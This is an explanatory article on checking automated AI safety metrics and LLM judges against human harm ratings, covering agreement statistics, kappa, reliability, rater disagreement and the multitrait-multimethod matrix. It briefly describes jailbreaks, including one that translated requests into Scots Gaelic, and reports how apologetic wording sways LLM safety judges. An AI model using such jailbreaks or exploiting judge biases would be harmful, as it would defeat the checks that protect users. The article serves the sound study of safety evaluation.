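# Checking automated AI safety metrics against human ratings of harm

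## What is compared when an automated safety metric is checked against human ratings?

An automated AI safety metric is a score that a program gives an AI system's output to estimate how harmful it is. The program may be a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, or a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade another model's answers, called an LLM judge. Developers rely on these metrics because people cannot read everything a system produces. To decide whether to trust a metric, they have people rate a sample of the output, or observe how the sample affects people, and compare the results with the automated scores. The meaning of the comparison depends on whether the people and the program were measuring the same thing.

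Automated safety metrics and human ratings can measure separate components of harm, such as refusal, abusive wording, detail, usability and severity. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a toxic gas, and it replies with a page of numbered steps in a dry technical tone. One step is wrong, so the procedure yields nothing. A string match for phrases such as "I cannot help" records that the model did not refuse. A moderation classifier, which flags hateful or threatening language, gives a low score. An LLM judge with a rubric for detail gives a high one. A chemist spots the wrong step and rates the answer useless as it stands, but adds that anyone who corrected it could injure many people. All four are right about what they assess, so a weak correlation between two of these scores would not by itself show which one to distrust.

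Souly, Lu and colleagues report a similar split in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They studied jailbreaks, which are ways of rewording a forbidden request so that a model stops refusing it. One model replied enthusiastically to such a request but only repeated the question in fragments. An LLM judge of harmfulness and OpenAI's moderation classifier both scored the reply 100% jailbroken. The researchers' own judge, which checks for useful information, scored it 0%.

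### Automated metrics and human measures

String matching takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time. Its weakness is that a reply can avoid refusing and still contain nothing useful, as Mu (2026) notes in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Toxicity and moderation classifiers can miss a dangerous answer written in neutral words, or flag a toxic rant that doesn't answer the question. Some developers therefore train a classifier for the task. The one in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and a response, and predicts whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

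LLM judges vary in how much structure they impose. Some give a single verdict on the whole answer. The StrongREJECT judge asks whether the model refused, rates how specific and how convincing the reply is on five-point scales, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal and a willing reply with no content both score zero. The formula has no term for severity, and errors lower the score only to the extent that they make the answer less convincing to the judge. A benchmark score averages results over a fixed set of prompts, often as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

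The cheapest human measure is a panel of lay raters. Souly and colleagues hired five people through a data-labelling company and spent their whole $2,500 budget on scoring 1,361 responses, or about $1.84 per response. Their LLM judge could score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their prompts in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar. A human score therefore cost several thousand times as much as an automated one.

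Experts can assess what lay raters cannot, but studies usually have fewer expert ratings. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) built a test of chatbot replies to American teenagers in mental distress. An LLM labelled every reply, and 30 also had expert judgments. The two matched exactly on 77% of those 30, with a margin of error of roughly fifteen points either way because the sample was small. They differed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning that the exchange did not state.

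A third kind of human measure records what happens to people who use a system. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) uses misinformation as an example. A test of outputs can show that a model states falsehoods, but whether anyone believes them depends on the reader and the setting. Measuring this requires an experiment with participants, as in studies of manipulation. Some effects appear only after repeated exposure, so a study must last long enough for them to develop. The paper's survey of evaluations up to October 2023 found few that measured effects on users.

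### Construct, reliability and validity

A construct is a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as the harmfulness of an answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) use *s* for the success criterion that researchers care about and *J* for the judge they use, which may be a string match, an LLM or a group of people. Researchers generally cannot access *s* directly, so human ratings are also an attempt to approximate it, though usually a better one than automated metrics.

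Reliability is the share of variance in a score that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) had one LLM question a model about Norwegian safety and legal scenarios and another grade the conversation from 0 to 100. For safety-trained models, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run result by 8.3 points on average, while the average of nine runs differed by 0.9. Some of that improvement is automatic because the ten-run result includes those nine runs, but an 8.3-point difference is large enough to reverse a close comparison between two models.

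Validity is the extent to which a score measures what its makers say it measures. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a study that defines undesirable behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could detect the word without error, so its scores would be perfectly reliable even though they were unrelated to safety.

Convergent validity is evidence that different methods of measuring the same construct give related scores. For example, if an LLM judge and a chemist both rate how usable dangerous answers are, their ratings should rise and fall together. Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. If the judge's usability scores correlate no more strongly with the chemist's usability ratings than with ratings of rudeness, the judge may be responding to tone. Researchers can test for both kinds of validity with a multitrait-multimethod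 matrix, which compares scores for several constructs, each measured by several methods.

The psychologist Samuel Messick described how a measure can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by including something irrelevant to it.

Counting every non-refusal as harm ignores whether the reply is coherent and has any real content. An earlier study reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that only translated questions into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, they got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They list the earlier study among those that relied on human judgment, so human scoring does not solve the problem if the criterion is too narrow.

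An automated safety metric can be swayed by features irrelevant to safety, such as an apology. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked eleven LLM judges which of two answers was safer, when the answers were identical except that one began with an apology. The correct verdict is a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic answer by a net 97 percentage points, and Command R favoured the other by 49. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers changed its win rate by up to 15 points. These judges are now old, and newer ones may do better on this test.

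Automated judges that agreed more closely with human raters were not reliably more resistant to artifacts such as apologetic wording. As Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain, if 80% of the safe answers in a human-rated sample contain an apology, a judge that has learned only to spot apologies will agree with the raters most of the time. It will then fail on any dataset where that pattern does not hold.

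### Scoring answers and ranking models

What is compared depends on how the metric will be used. If it will be used to block dangerous replies, it has to judge each reply correctly, so researchers count how often the metric and human raters agree on individual responses. A developer choosing between two models needs to know which is safer overall, and averages many scores for each model before comparing them. To check a metric for this use, researchers compute a rank correlation, such as Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau, which equals 1 when the metric and humans put the models in the same order and is near 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

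A metric can do well on rankings and badly on answers. *Judging the Judges* (2024) compares such a metric to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down and still puts the class in the right order. The arithmetic is simple for a yes-or-no score. Let *p* be the share of a model's answers that are truly harmful, *t* the chance that the judge flags a harmful answer, and *f* the chance that it flags a harmless one. The share it flags is then

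$$f + (t - f)\,p$$

A metric that scores a model by the percentage of its answers flagged as harmful will flag some fraction *t* of the harmful answers and some fraction *f* of the harmless ones. If *t* exceeds *f* and both are the same for every model, the model with the larger share of harmful answers gets the higher score, however many individual verdicts are wrong. For example, if *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1, a model with 30% harmful answers scores 31%, and one with 20% scores 24%. But if the worse model often apologises before it complies, and this lowers *t* to 0.4 for its answers alone, its score falls to 19% and it looks safer than the other model.

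The accuracy of a ranking therefore depends on whether the judge's errors fall evenly across models. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark of safety across countries, includes a simulation that flipped judge labels at random 1,000 times, at error rates based on observed disagreement and at higher ones. The model rankings stayed close to the original, with mean Spearman correlations between 0.933 and 0.975. The simulation covered only random errors, so it does not rule out a systematic bias for or against particular models. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that judge behaviour that is constant across models is enough to recover a ranking from two-level scores, but not from scores with three or more levels.

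High model-level correlations are also based on few data points. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, reports a correlation of 0.962 between a group of LLM judges and human raters. This was calculated from 20 combinations of model and task type, so some of the correlation may arise because certain tasks are riskier for every model. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of general chat, had five LLM judges rank nine systems and compared each ranking with the one from human votes. Agreement ranged from a tau of 0.167 to 0.889. With so few systems, the ranking statistic could not distinguish a biased judge from one that errs at random.

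Rankings change most easily between models with similar scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models using twelve wordings of the judge's instructions. The safest and least safe models kept their ranks, while models in the middle swapped places.

A metric can be close to human scores on average and still rank jailbreak methods poorly. Souly and colleagues compared automated scores with human ones both response by response and as rankings of 17 jailbreak methods. OpenAI's moderation classifier had an average error of 0.197 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the 0.205 of PAIR, an LLM judge. Yet its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of −0.10 with the human ranking, compared with 0.25 for PAIR. The human raters gave most responses a zero, so a classifier that rarely flags anything has a low average error. On the responses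 that people considered harmful, the error of OpenAI's classifier was 0.761.

Severe cases need a separate check. Gautam and colleagues warn that a judge can rank models correctly while underrating the severity of their worst failures. Their smallest judge rated 44% of the serious cases as low-risk or acceptable. The reference ratings came from a stronger LLM, not a human panel, so this figure measures disagreement between judges. Still, a miss rate that high would rule out the small judge as a filter, even if it ranked models correctly.

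Even a valid score can be used to compare two models only if it means the same thing for both. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence. For example, an attack success rate that counts the best of many attempts estimates a different quantity from one that counts a single attempt.

### How far common metrics stand from harm

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79% reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The review also found that 81% cover only known risks, which the designers define in advance and test with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreak prompts, and that 68% use isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative, but the proportions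 are lopsided enough that the overall pattern would hold even if many benchmarks were miscoded.

The paper describes the result as a proxy of a proxy, because designers turn an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts and then turn the replies into a number. To better reflect real use, it multiplies the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Weighting widens the gap. By the paper's formula, unrefused self-harm requests make up about one query in 90,000 and unrefused sexual ones about one in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from its own inputs.) The weighted number still measures only exposure, and nobody has checked how many of those replies hurt anyone.

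An older and broader literature has the same gap. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics principles from 257 papers, most of which predate the current generation of chatbots. Nearly half of the measures are for fairness. Of the 791, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, and 25.4% the interaction between output and user, with some measures counted in more than one category.

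Rismani and colleagues distinguish hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm, from the harm people experience. The HONEST score, for instance, measures a hazard, the proportion of a model's completions that contain offensive content. It doesn't measure how those completions affected the people who read them. In their whole collection, they found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its output, to harm that users experienced. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the score, so developers using the others have no stated score at which to act.

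## What does agreement with human raters show, and how reliable are the raters?

Developers often report a single figure for how well an automated metric matches human ratings, such as 93% agreement. That figure depends on the quality of the metric, but also on the share of harmful answers in the sample, the formula used to calculate agreement, and the raters. A metric can therefore look good or bad for reasons unrelated to how well it detects harm.

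### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of outputs that the metric and a human rater label the same way. Some of that agreement is due to chance. If an LLM judge and a person each independently chose 90% of replies at random to label safe and labeled the rest unsafe, they would still agree on 82% of all replies (0.9² + 0.1²).

Cohen's kappa removes the part that luck would produce. Let *p*ₒ be the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Then

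$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = p_J\,p_H + (1 - p_J)(1 - p_H)$$

where *p*_J and *p*_H are the shares of replies that the judge and the human label harmful. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from shuffled labels. It works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a bigger disagreement than ratings of 4 and 5.

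For numerical scores, researchers usually report Pearson's correlation. With judge scores *x* and human scores *y*,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \,\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

Correlation, like a ranking, is unaffected by a constant difference between the two sets of scores, so an automated judge can have a correlation of 1 with human ratings and still be far too strict to use as a filter.

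### High agreement with low kappa

In most safety tests, one label is much more common than the other. The table shows two invented samples of 1,000 replies each. The judge and the human disagree equally often in both samples.

| | Half the replies harmful | Few replies harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 480 | 10 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 20 | 20 |
| Only the human says harmful | 20 | 20 |
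| Both say harmless | 480 | 950 |
| Agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 94.2% |
| Kappa | 0.92 | 0.31 |

When few replies are harmful, the judge flags only 10 of the 30 that the human considers harmful. A program that called every reply harmless would agree with the human on 97% of replies, more than the judge does, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa also changes with the share of harmful replies, even when the judge's accuracy on each type of reply stays the same. Statisticians call this the prevalence effect. For example, a judge that correctly labels 90% of harmful replies and 90% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.80 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.43 if 5% are. The drop partly reflects a real problem, since at 5% only about a third of the replies the judge flags are harmful. But readers cannot compare kappas from two datasets without knowing how common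 harm was in each. Publishing the four counts (harmful and harmless replies, each flagged or not flagged) lets readers calculate whatever statistic they need.

*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested AI counsellors by having an LLM play clients in distress and try to draw out harmful replies. An LLM judge rated severity from 1 to 5, with scores of 2 or more counted as harmful. Two experts, who did not see the judge's scores, then labelled 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not. The judge agreed with one expert on 86.8% of dialogues, with the other on 80.0%, and with their combined verdict on 77.9%. The paper calls this strong alignment, but raw agreement can be high by chance when most dialogues get the same label. The kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were 0.327, 0.387 and 0.342, which a common rule of thumb classes as only fair.

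The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts. The expert with the higher agreement, called Expert A here, gave a definite verdict on 91 dialogues. Expert A and the judge both called 75 of these harmful and 4 harmless. They disagreed on the other 12, of which the judge called 5 harmful and Expert A called 7 harmful. The judge therefore agreed with Expert A on 79 of the 91 dialogues, or 87%, while a judge that labelled every dialogue harmful would have agreed on 82, or 90%. Of the 11 dialogues the judge called harmless, Expert A called 7 harmful.

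A few verdicts can also change such a kappa considerably. If Expert A had changed two of those seven verdicts to harmless, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to 0.48. Because the sample contains so few harmless dialogues, the study provides little evidence about whether the judge recognises a safe reply.

### The direction of errors

Two judges with the same level of agreement with human raters can make opposite mistakes. One that flags harmless replies makes a model look worse than it is and wastes reviewers' time, while one that clears harmful replies makes it look safer than it is.

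Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested a way of training models to refuse harmful requests, using GPT-4o-mini to judge all the results. To check whether the judge called harmful replies safe or safe replies unsafe, they drew 100 replies it had labelled unsafe and 100 it had labelled safe. Two of the researchers labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdicts or which model had written each reply, then settled their differences. The judge matched the settled labels on 93% of replies, for a kappa of 0.86. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, the judge had called a harmful reply safe.

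The balanced sample overstates the share of harmful replies that the judge catches. In the audit, the judge caught 99 of 112 harmful replies, or 88%. But for models trained with the paper's new method, it flagged only about 10% of replies to three sets of harmful prompts. If the audit's error rates apply to these replies, 13% of the ones the judge didn't flag are also harmful. The true rate of harmful replies would then be about 22%, more than double the judge's figure, and the judge would be catching fewer than half of them. The 13% is based on only 100 replies, so anything from 8% to 21% is plausible, and those replies are pooled from models with very different amounts of safety training.

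Kumar and colleagues argue that, because of these misses, the real improvement from their new method is larger than the measured one. By the judge's ratings, the method cut the rate of harmful replies by 13.6 percentage points compared with standard training. The real improvement is larger if the judge misses the same fraction of harmful replies from every model. If instead the same fraction of the replies it clears is harmful for every model, the improvement shrinks to 11.7 points. Counting the judge's errors separately for each training method would show which assumption is closer to the truth.

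Whether a judge looks lenient or strict can also depend on which expert it is compared with. The counselling judge was slightly lenient compared with Expert A, with 7 missed harms and 5 false alarms, but strict compared with Expert B, with 4 missed harms and 14 false alarms. The judge's scores were the same in both comparisons, so the difference came from the experts.

### The reliability ceiling

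Human ratings also contain error, because people get tired, read carelessly, or interpret the instructions differently. Lee and colleagues do not say how often their two experts agreed with each other, but their figures give a range. Of the 86 dialogues in the combined comparison, the experts agreed that 62 were harmful and can have agreed that at most 8 were harmless, so they agreed on between 72% and 81%. No judge could have matched both experts on the dialogues where they disagreed. The judge agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, or better.

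Classical test theory, the traditional statistics of psychological testing, describes how rater error limits a correlation. Write the metric's score *M* and the human score *H* as a stable part plus random error:

$$M = T_M + E_M, \qquad H = T_H + E_H$$

The stable part *T* is the average over many repeated measurements, so reliability *R* is the share of a score's variance that comes from *T*. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add to the variance of each score but nothing to the covariance between them. It follows that

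$$r_{MH} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(T_M, T_H)}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_H} = \rho_T \cdot \frac{\sigma_{T_M}}{\sigma_M} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{T_H}}{\sigma_H} = \rho_T \sqrt{R_M R_H}$$

where *ρ*_T is the correlation between the stable parts. Since *ρ*_T cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose the metric has a reliability of 0.9 and a single human rater 0.5. The ceiling is then 0.67, and an observed correlation of 0.60 is close to the best that any metric with that reliability could achieve.

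Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of *ρ*_T:

$$\hat{\rho}_T = \frac{r_{MH}}{\sqrt{R_M R_H}}$$

This is the correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman introduced in 1904. In the example it turns 0.60 into 0.89. A developer can also raise the highest correlation the metric can reach by averaging several raters. The average of *k* raters, each with reliability *R*, has a reliability of *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*), so the average of five raters with a reliability of 0.5 each has a reliability of 0.83. The same metric should then correlate with that average at about 0.77 without correction.

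The correction can mislead in several ways. If a polite tone sways both the judge and the raters, their errors are related, and the formula inflates a correlation that was already too high. An estimate of reliability that is too low also raises the result, sometimes above 1. Dividing by the ceiling widens the margin of error too. The stable part of the human ratings, *T*_H, can also be wrong, because it leaves out any dangerous detail that every rater overlooks. The corrected figure also describes measures without random error, but a developer who uses the judge as a filter gets its actual scores, which include that error.

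### Reliability figures that do not describe the judge

A judge's reliability is hard to estimate. Many formulas are appealing because they need only one round of scoring and no human labels. Zhu (2026) tested three of them in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu assembled 210 short answers to science questions from known components, so there was a definite correct verdict on each of ten checklist items, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score them. On the 180 answers with usable scores, 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong.

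One of the formulas, KR-20, measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It came to 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, which contain no errors, so a reader could learn almost nothing about the judge's reliability from it. In simulations with a fixed error rate, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by making the answers vary more in quality. The judge's errors also tended to fall in the same answers, which raised KR-20 to 0.522 from the 0.47 that scattered errors would have produced.

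The other two statistics look like the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision. For the error-free verdicts, that probability was 1, but one statistic ranged from 0.54 to 0.68 and the other from 0.75 to 0.85, depending on the pass mark.

The correction for attenuation also fails here if it uses the wrong measure of reliability. The judge's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals. Dividing this by the maximum correlation implied by the two KR-20 values gives 1.76, which is impossible for a correlation. KR-20 counts variation from the choice of the ten checklist items as error, but both sets of scores used the same checklist, so they shared that error. The correlation of 0.92 also barely reflects the judge's leniency. The judge credited answers with items they lacked 10.4% of the time and overlooked items they contained only 0.1% of the time.

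Zhu used one judge and no safety data, but the problem comes from the formulas and would arise with safety scores too. Reliability estimates are better when researchers vary the source of error they want to measure. This requires at least two people to rate the same replies independently, or a judge to score them again with reworded instructions. Repeated runs with the same wording capture only the randomness in the judge's output. Reliability also depends on how much the replies in the sample differ in harmfulness. Raters who easily separate weather questions from bomb recipes may be far less reliable on borderline replies, so a reliability estimate from one set of replies should not be used to correct results from another.

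### Reliability by component of harm

The same raters can be reliable on one component of harm but not another. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations between chatbots and users in distress, some of whom held delusional beliefs. An LLM judge scored each reply on three safety measures and four empathy measures. Five trained annotators scored a sample of 180 replies on the same scales, with 158 scored by at least two annotators.

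The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last column is the judge's alpha divided by the square root of the raters' alpha. This calculation treats alpha as a reliability and assumes that the judge's scores contain no random error.

| Component | Alpha between raters | Alpha between judge and raters | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming a delusion | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
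| Enabling harm | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Directing the user to help | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Validating emotions | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Giving unsolicited advice | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

The judge's alphas were much lower for empathy than for safety. For validating emotions, most of the gap could come from the raters, who agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with them. Relative to the ceiling set by rater agreement, the judge did as well on this measure as on the safety measures, but it did worse on the other three empathy measures. The comparison is rough, because alpha also falls when raters use different parts of the scale, and the ceiling would be higher if each judge score were compared with several raters' combined verdict.

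Aquilina and colleagues attribute the low alphas for empathy to the subjectivity of judging it. Prevalence may also contribute, because if chatbots rarely dismiss a user's emotions, a few stray ratings are enough to lower alpha. Publishing the distribution of ratings would help separate these explanations.

### Rater error and difference of opinion

Reliability formulas count every difference between raters as error. This makes sense for questions with a right answer, such as whether a chemical procedure works, but less so for judgments of how bad something is, because two careful raters may hold different views.

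In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built a dataset to study such differences. They chose 150 prompts, mostly of intermediate harm, and had 100 people in the United States rate the harmfulness of all 150 from 0 to 100. Raters disagreed, for example, about a prompt asking which objects academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27% of the variance in ratings. The raters' traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while male, liberal or more educated raters gave lower ones.

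The traits explain too little for a developer to infer someone's view of harm from a demographic profile. A person's own past ratings are more informative. When Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one person's ratings of 100 prompts, it predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of 20 points, compared with 25 points when they showed it the panel's average ratings instead. Pure carelessness can't be predicted, so part of the disagreement must be stable. That part may not be moral disagreement, because someone who habitually uses the top of the scale is just as predictable as someone with strict values. Researchers would have to ask the same people to rate the same prompts twice to find out how much of the remaining disagreement is noise.

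Even a single rater may find two labels defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of validating LLM judges, one that forces raters to choose a single label and one that allows an item several correct labels. The judges that did best with forced choice could be among the worst when items could have several correct labels, because people and judges settle doubtful cases differently when they have to pick one answer.

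An invented example shows how the ranking of two automated judges can flip depending on how ambiguous replies are scored. Of 100 replies, 60 are clear and 40 could reasonably be called safe or unsafe. Raters who must choose call all 40 unsafe, to be cautious. The first judge labels every clear reply correctly but calls the 40 safe, so it agrees with the raters on 60% of replies. The second makes 10 mistakes on clear replies but also calls all 40 ambiguous replies unsafe, so it agrees on 90%. If either label counts as correct for the ambiguous replies, the first judge scores 100% and the second still scores 90%. A developer whose policy is to block anything doubtful might still prefer the second judge, but should know that its advantage is that it follows this policy, and that it makes more mistakes on clear replies.

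### Majority vote or the full distribution

Most validation studies reduce several human ratings to one label, by a vote or by discussion. This cancels some random error and produces the yes-or-no label that a filter needs. But under a majority vote, a reply that 5 of 100 people call harmful gets the same label as one that 45 call harmful, so an automated judge gets no credit for giving the second reply a less certain score. Voting can also hide the views of the people most affected by the harm. If a slur offends mainly members of a small group, they will usually be outvoted on whether it is harmful.

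Dropping uncertain cases has a similar effect. Lee and colleagues left out a dialogue whenever an expert gave a neutral verdict, which removed 9 or 10 of the 100 dialogues for each expert and 14 from the combined comparison. These were probably the hardest dialogues to judge, so the reported agreement is likely somewhat higher than it would be with them included.

Keeping the whole distribution lets researchers compare the judge's score with the share of people who see harm. The prompt ratings offer some support for graded scores, because WildGuard, a safety classifier, came closer to the human ratings when Li and colleagues used its probabilities than when they used its yes-or-no labels. But estimating the share precisely takes many raters. When people are evenly split, the standard error of the share is 22 percentage points with five raters per reply and 5 points with 100. Li and colleagues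 collected 15,000 ratings on 150 prompts, enough to cover 3,000 prompts with five raters each.

The choice of raters, and how to treat their disagreements, should depend on which component of harm they are rating. A few experts who discuss their disagreements will judge whether instructions would work more accurately than a large, divided crowd. When raters judge how offensive or severe a reply is, the spread of opinion is part of the result, and the developer can decide openly how large a minority must object before it acts. A practical compromise is to collect a few ratings for every reply and many more for those where the first raters disagree.

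### Agreement among LLM judges

Some developers skip human raters and rely on agreement among several LLM judges. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested how much six judges agree. The judges all assessed the same chatbot replies, answering yes or no to whether each reply refused, was safe, was helpful, gave an explanation, included warnings and took account of cultural cues. The replies were to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, requests for automated decisions such as hiring, and prompts about violence, self-harm or crime.

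Alpha for whether the English replies were safe was 0.60 in the violence set and −0.04 in the advice set, even though the judges' labels in the advice set matched 74% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not be giving it. The other judges used a more permissive standard and would overrule Haiku in a majority vote, although a financial regulator might well agree with Haiku's labels. The judges agreed far more about features visible in the reply, such as refusals, for which alpha was 0.90 in the violence set.

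Changing the judge can matter just as much in counselling. When Lee and colleagues had a second LLM rescore the counsellors' replies, it agreed with the original judge on only 41% to 62% of them, depending on which model wrote them. They took chance agreement to be 50%, but it depends on how often each judge flags harm. If one judge flagged 95% of replies and the other 40%, they would agree on 41% by chance. They attribute the remaining disagreement to differences between the counsellor models. Those differences could make some replies harder to score, but both judges scored the same replies, so they must also have applied different standards.

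A judge's consistency with itself is no better evidence of validity, since a perfectly reliable score can still be unrelated to safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the replies into five languages and found that GPT-4o-mini gave each advice reply the same safety label in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less consistent. It labelled one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but labelled the English original safe even though it also lacked them.

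The study used no human labels, so it cannot show which judge was right when they disagreed, or whether they were right when they agreed. LLMs learn from overlapping text and may make the same mistakes, such as favoring replies with apologetic wording. Human ratings or tests with edited replies could reveal such a mistake, but adding more LLM judges would not.

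## How does the multitrait-multimethod matrix test whether two measures capture the same harm?

An LLM judge's manipulation scores may correlate with human ratings of manipulation and still measure something else, such as how unpleasant an answer sounds. This can happen if people also score unpleasant answers as more manipulative. To detect the problem, a developer has to measure several harms and check whether each of the judge's scores correlates most strongly with the human rating of the same harm.

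The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations used to test whether two measures capture the same harm. In a safety study, the traits are kinds or components of harm, and the methods might be an LLM judge and a panel of people.

### The problem Campbell and Fiske addressed

Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that every score reflects both a trait and a way of measuring it, so two scores can correlate because they share either one. They trace the point to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, who reported in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which was too high to be believable. Raters seemed to form a general impression of each teacher and let it influence every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. In the 1950s psychologists usually defended a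 test by showing that it correlated with another test of the same trait, or by publishing the correlations among several traits measured in a single way. Campbell and Fiske argued that neither was enough, because neither separates the effect of the trait from the effect of the method.

A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. The classic example is the George Washington Social Intelligence Test. In data from 1936, three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but at 0.29 to 0.40 with subtests of general mental alertness that used different kinds of task. The scores gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

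### The parts of the matrix

Suppose a developer wants to check an LLM judge that scores chatbot responses for dangerous assistance, hateful content and manipulation. The judge and a panel of people each rate the same 600 responses for all three traits. The figures below are invented.

| | Judge: danger | Judge: hate | Judge: manipulation | People: danger | People: hate | People: manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
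| Judge: danger | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Judge: hate | 0.48 | (0.92) | | | | |
| Judge: manipulation | 0.55 | 0.60 | (0.88) | | | |
| People: danger | **0.58** | 0.20 | 0.21 | (0.72) | | |
| People: hate | 0.18 | **0.66** | 0.28 | 0.20 | (0.76) | |
| People: manipulation | 0.17 | 0.24 | **0.30** | 0.22 | 0.25 | (0.50) |

The values in brackets are reliabilities. The judge is consistent on every trait, while the human raters are fairly consistent on danger and hate but much less so on manipulation. Campbell and Fiske treat reliability and validity as two ends of a continuum. Reliability is agreement between two measurements of the same trait made with the most similar methods possible, and validity is agreement between measurements made with the most different methods possible.

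The values in bold are correlations between the judge's ratings and the people's ratings of the same trait. They are the evidence of convergent validity. Most validation studies of safety metrics report only figures of this kind, and often just one.

Two triangles in the matrix each contain three correlations between different traits measured by the same method. These correlations are 0.48, 0.55 and 0.60 for the judge and 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25 for the human ratings. They can be high because the traits really occur together or because something about the method affects every score, such as a general impression that an answer is bad.

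The remaining six values, from 0.17 to 0.28, are correlations between different traits measured by different methods, such as the judge's danger score and the people's hate rating. These correlations serve as a baseline and should be close to zero if the traits are unrelated and the methods have nothing in common.

### Applying the four criteria

Campbell and Fiske first require each same-trait correlation to be clearly above zero and large enough to justify looking further. All three are above zero. The lowest, 0.30 for manipulation, has a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.37 with 600 responses. A developer who measured only manipulation might stop here and conclude that the judge works, though not very well.

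Each same-trait correlation should also exceed the baseline values in its own row and column. The danger correlation, 0.58, is well above the highest of its baseline values, 0.21, and the hate correlation, 0.66, is well above its highest, 0.28. Manipulation barely passes, because the judge's manipulation score correlates at 0.30 with the people's ratings of manipulation and at 0.28 with their ratings of hate. The standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so another sample could easily reverse it. Campbell and Fiske remark that this requirement may seem too obvious to state, yet published tests often failed it.

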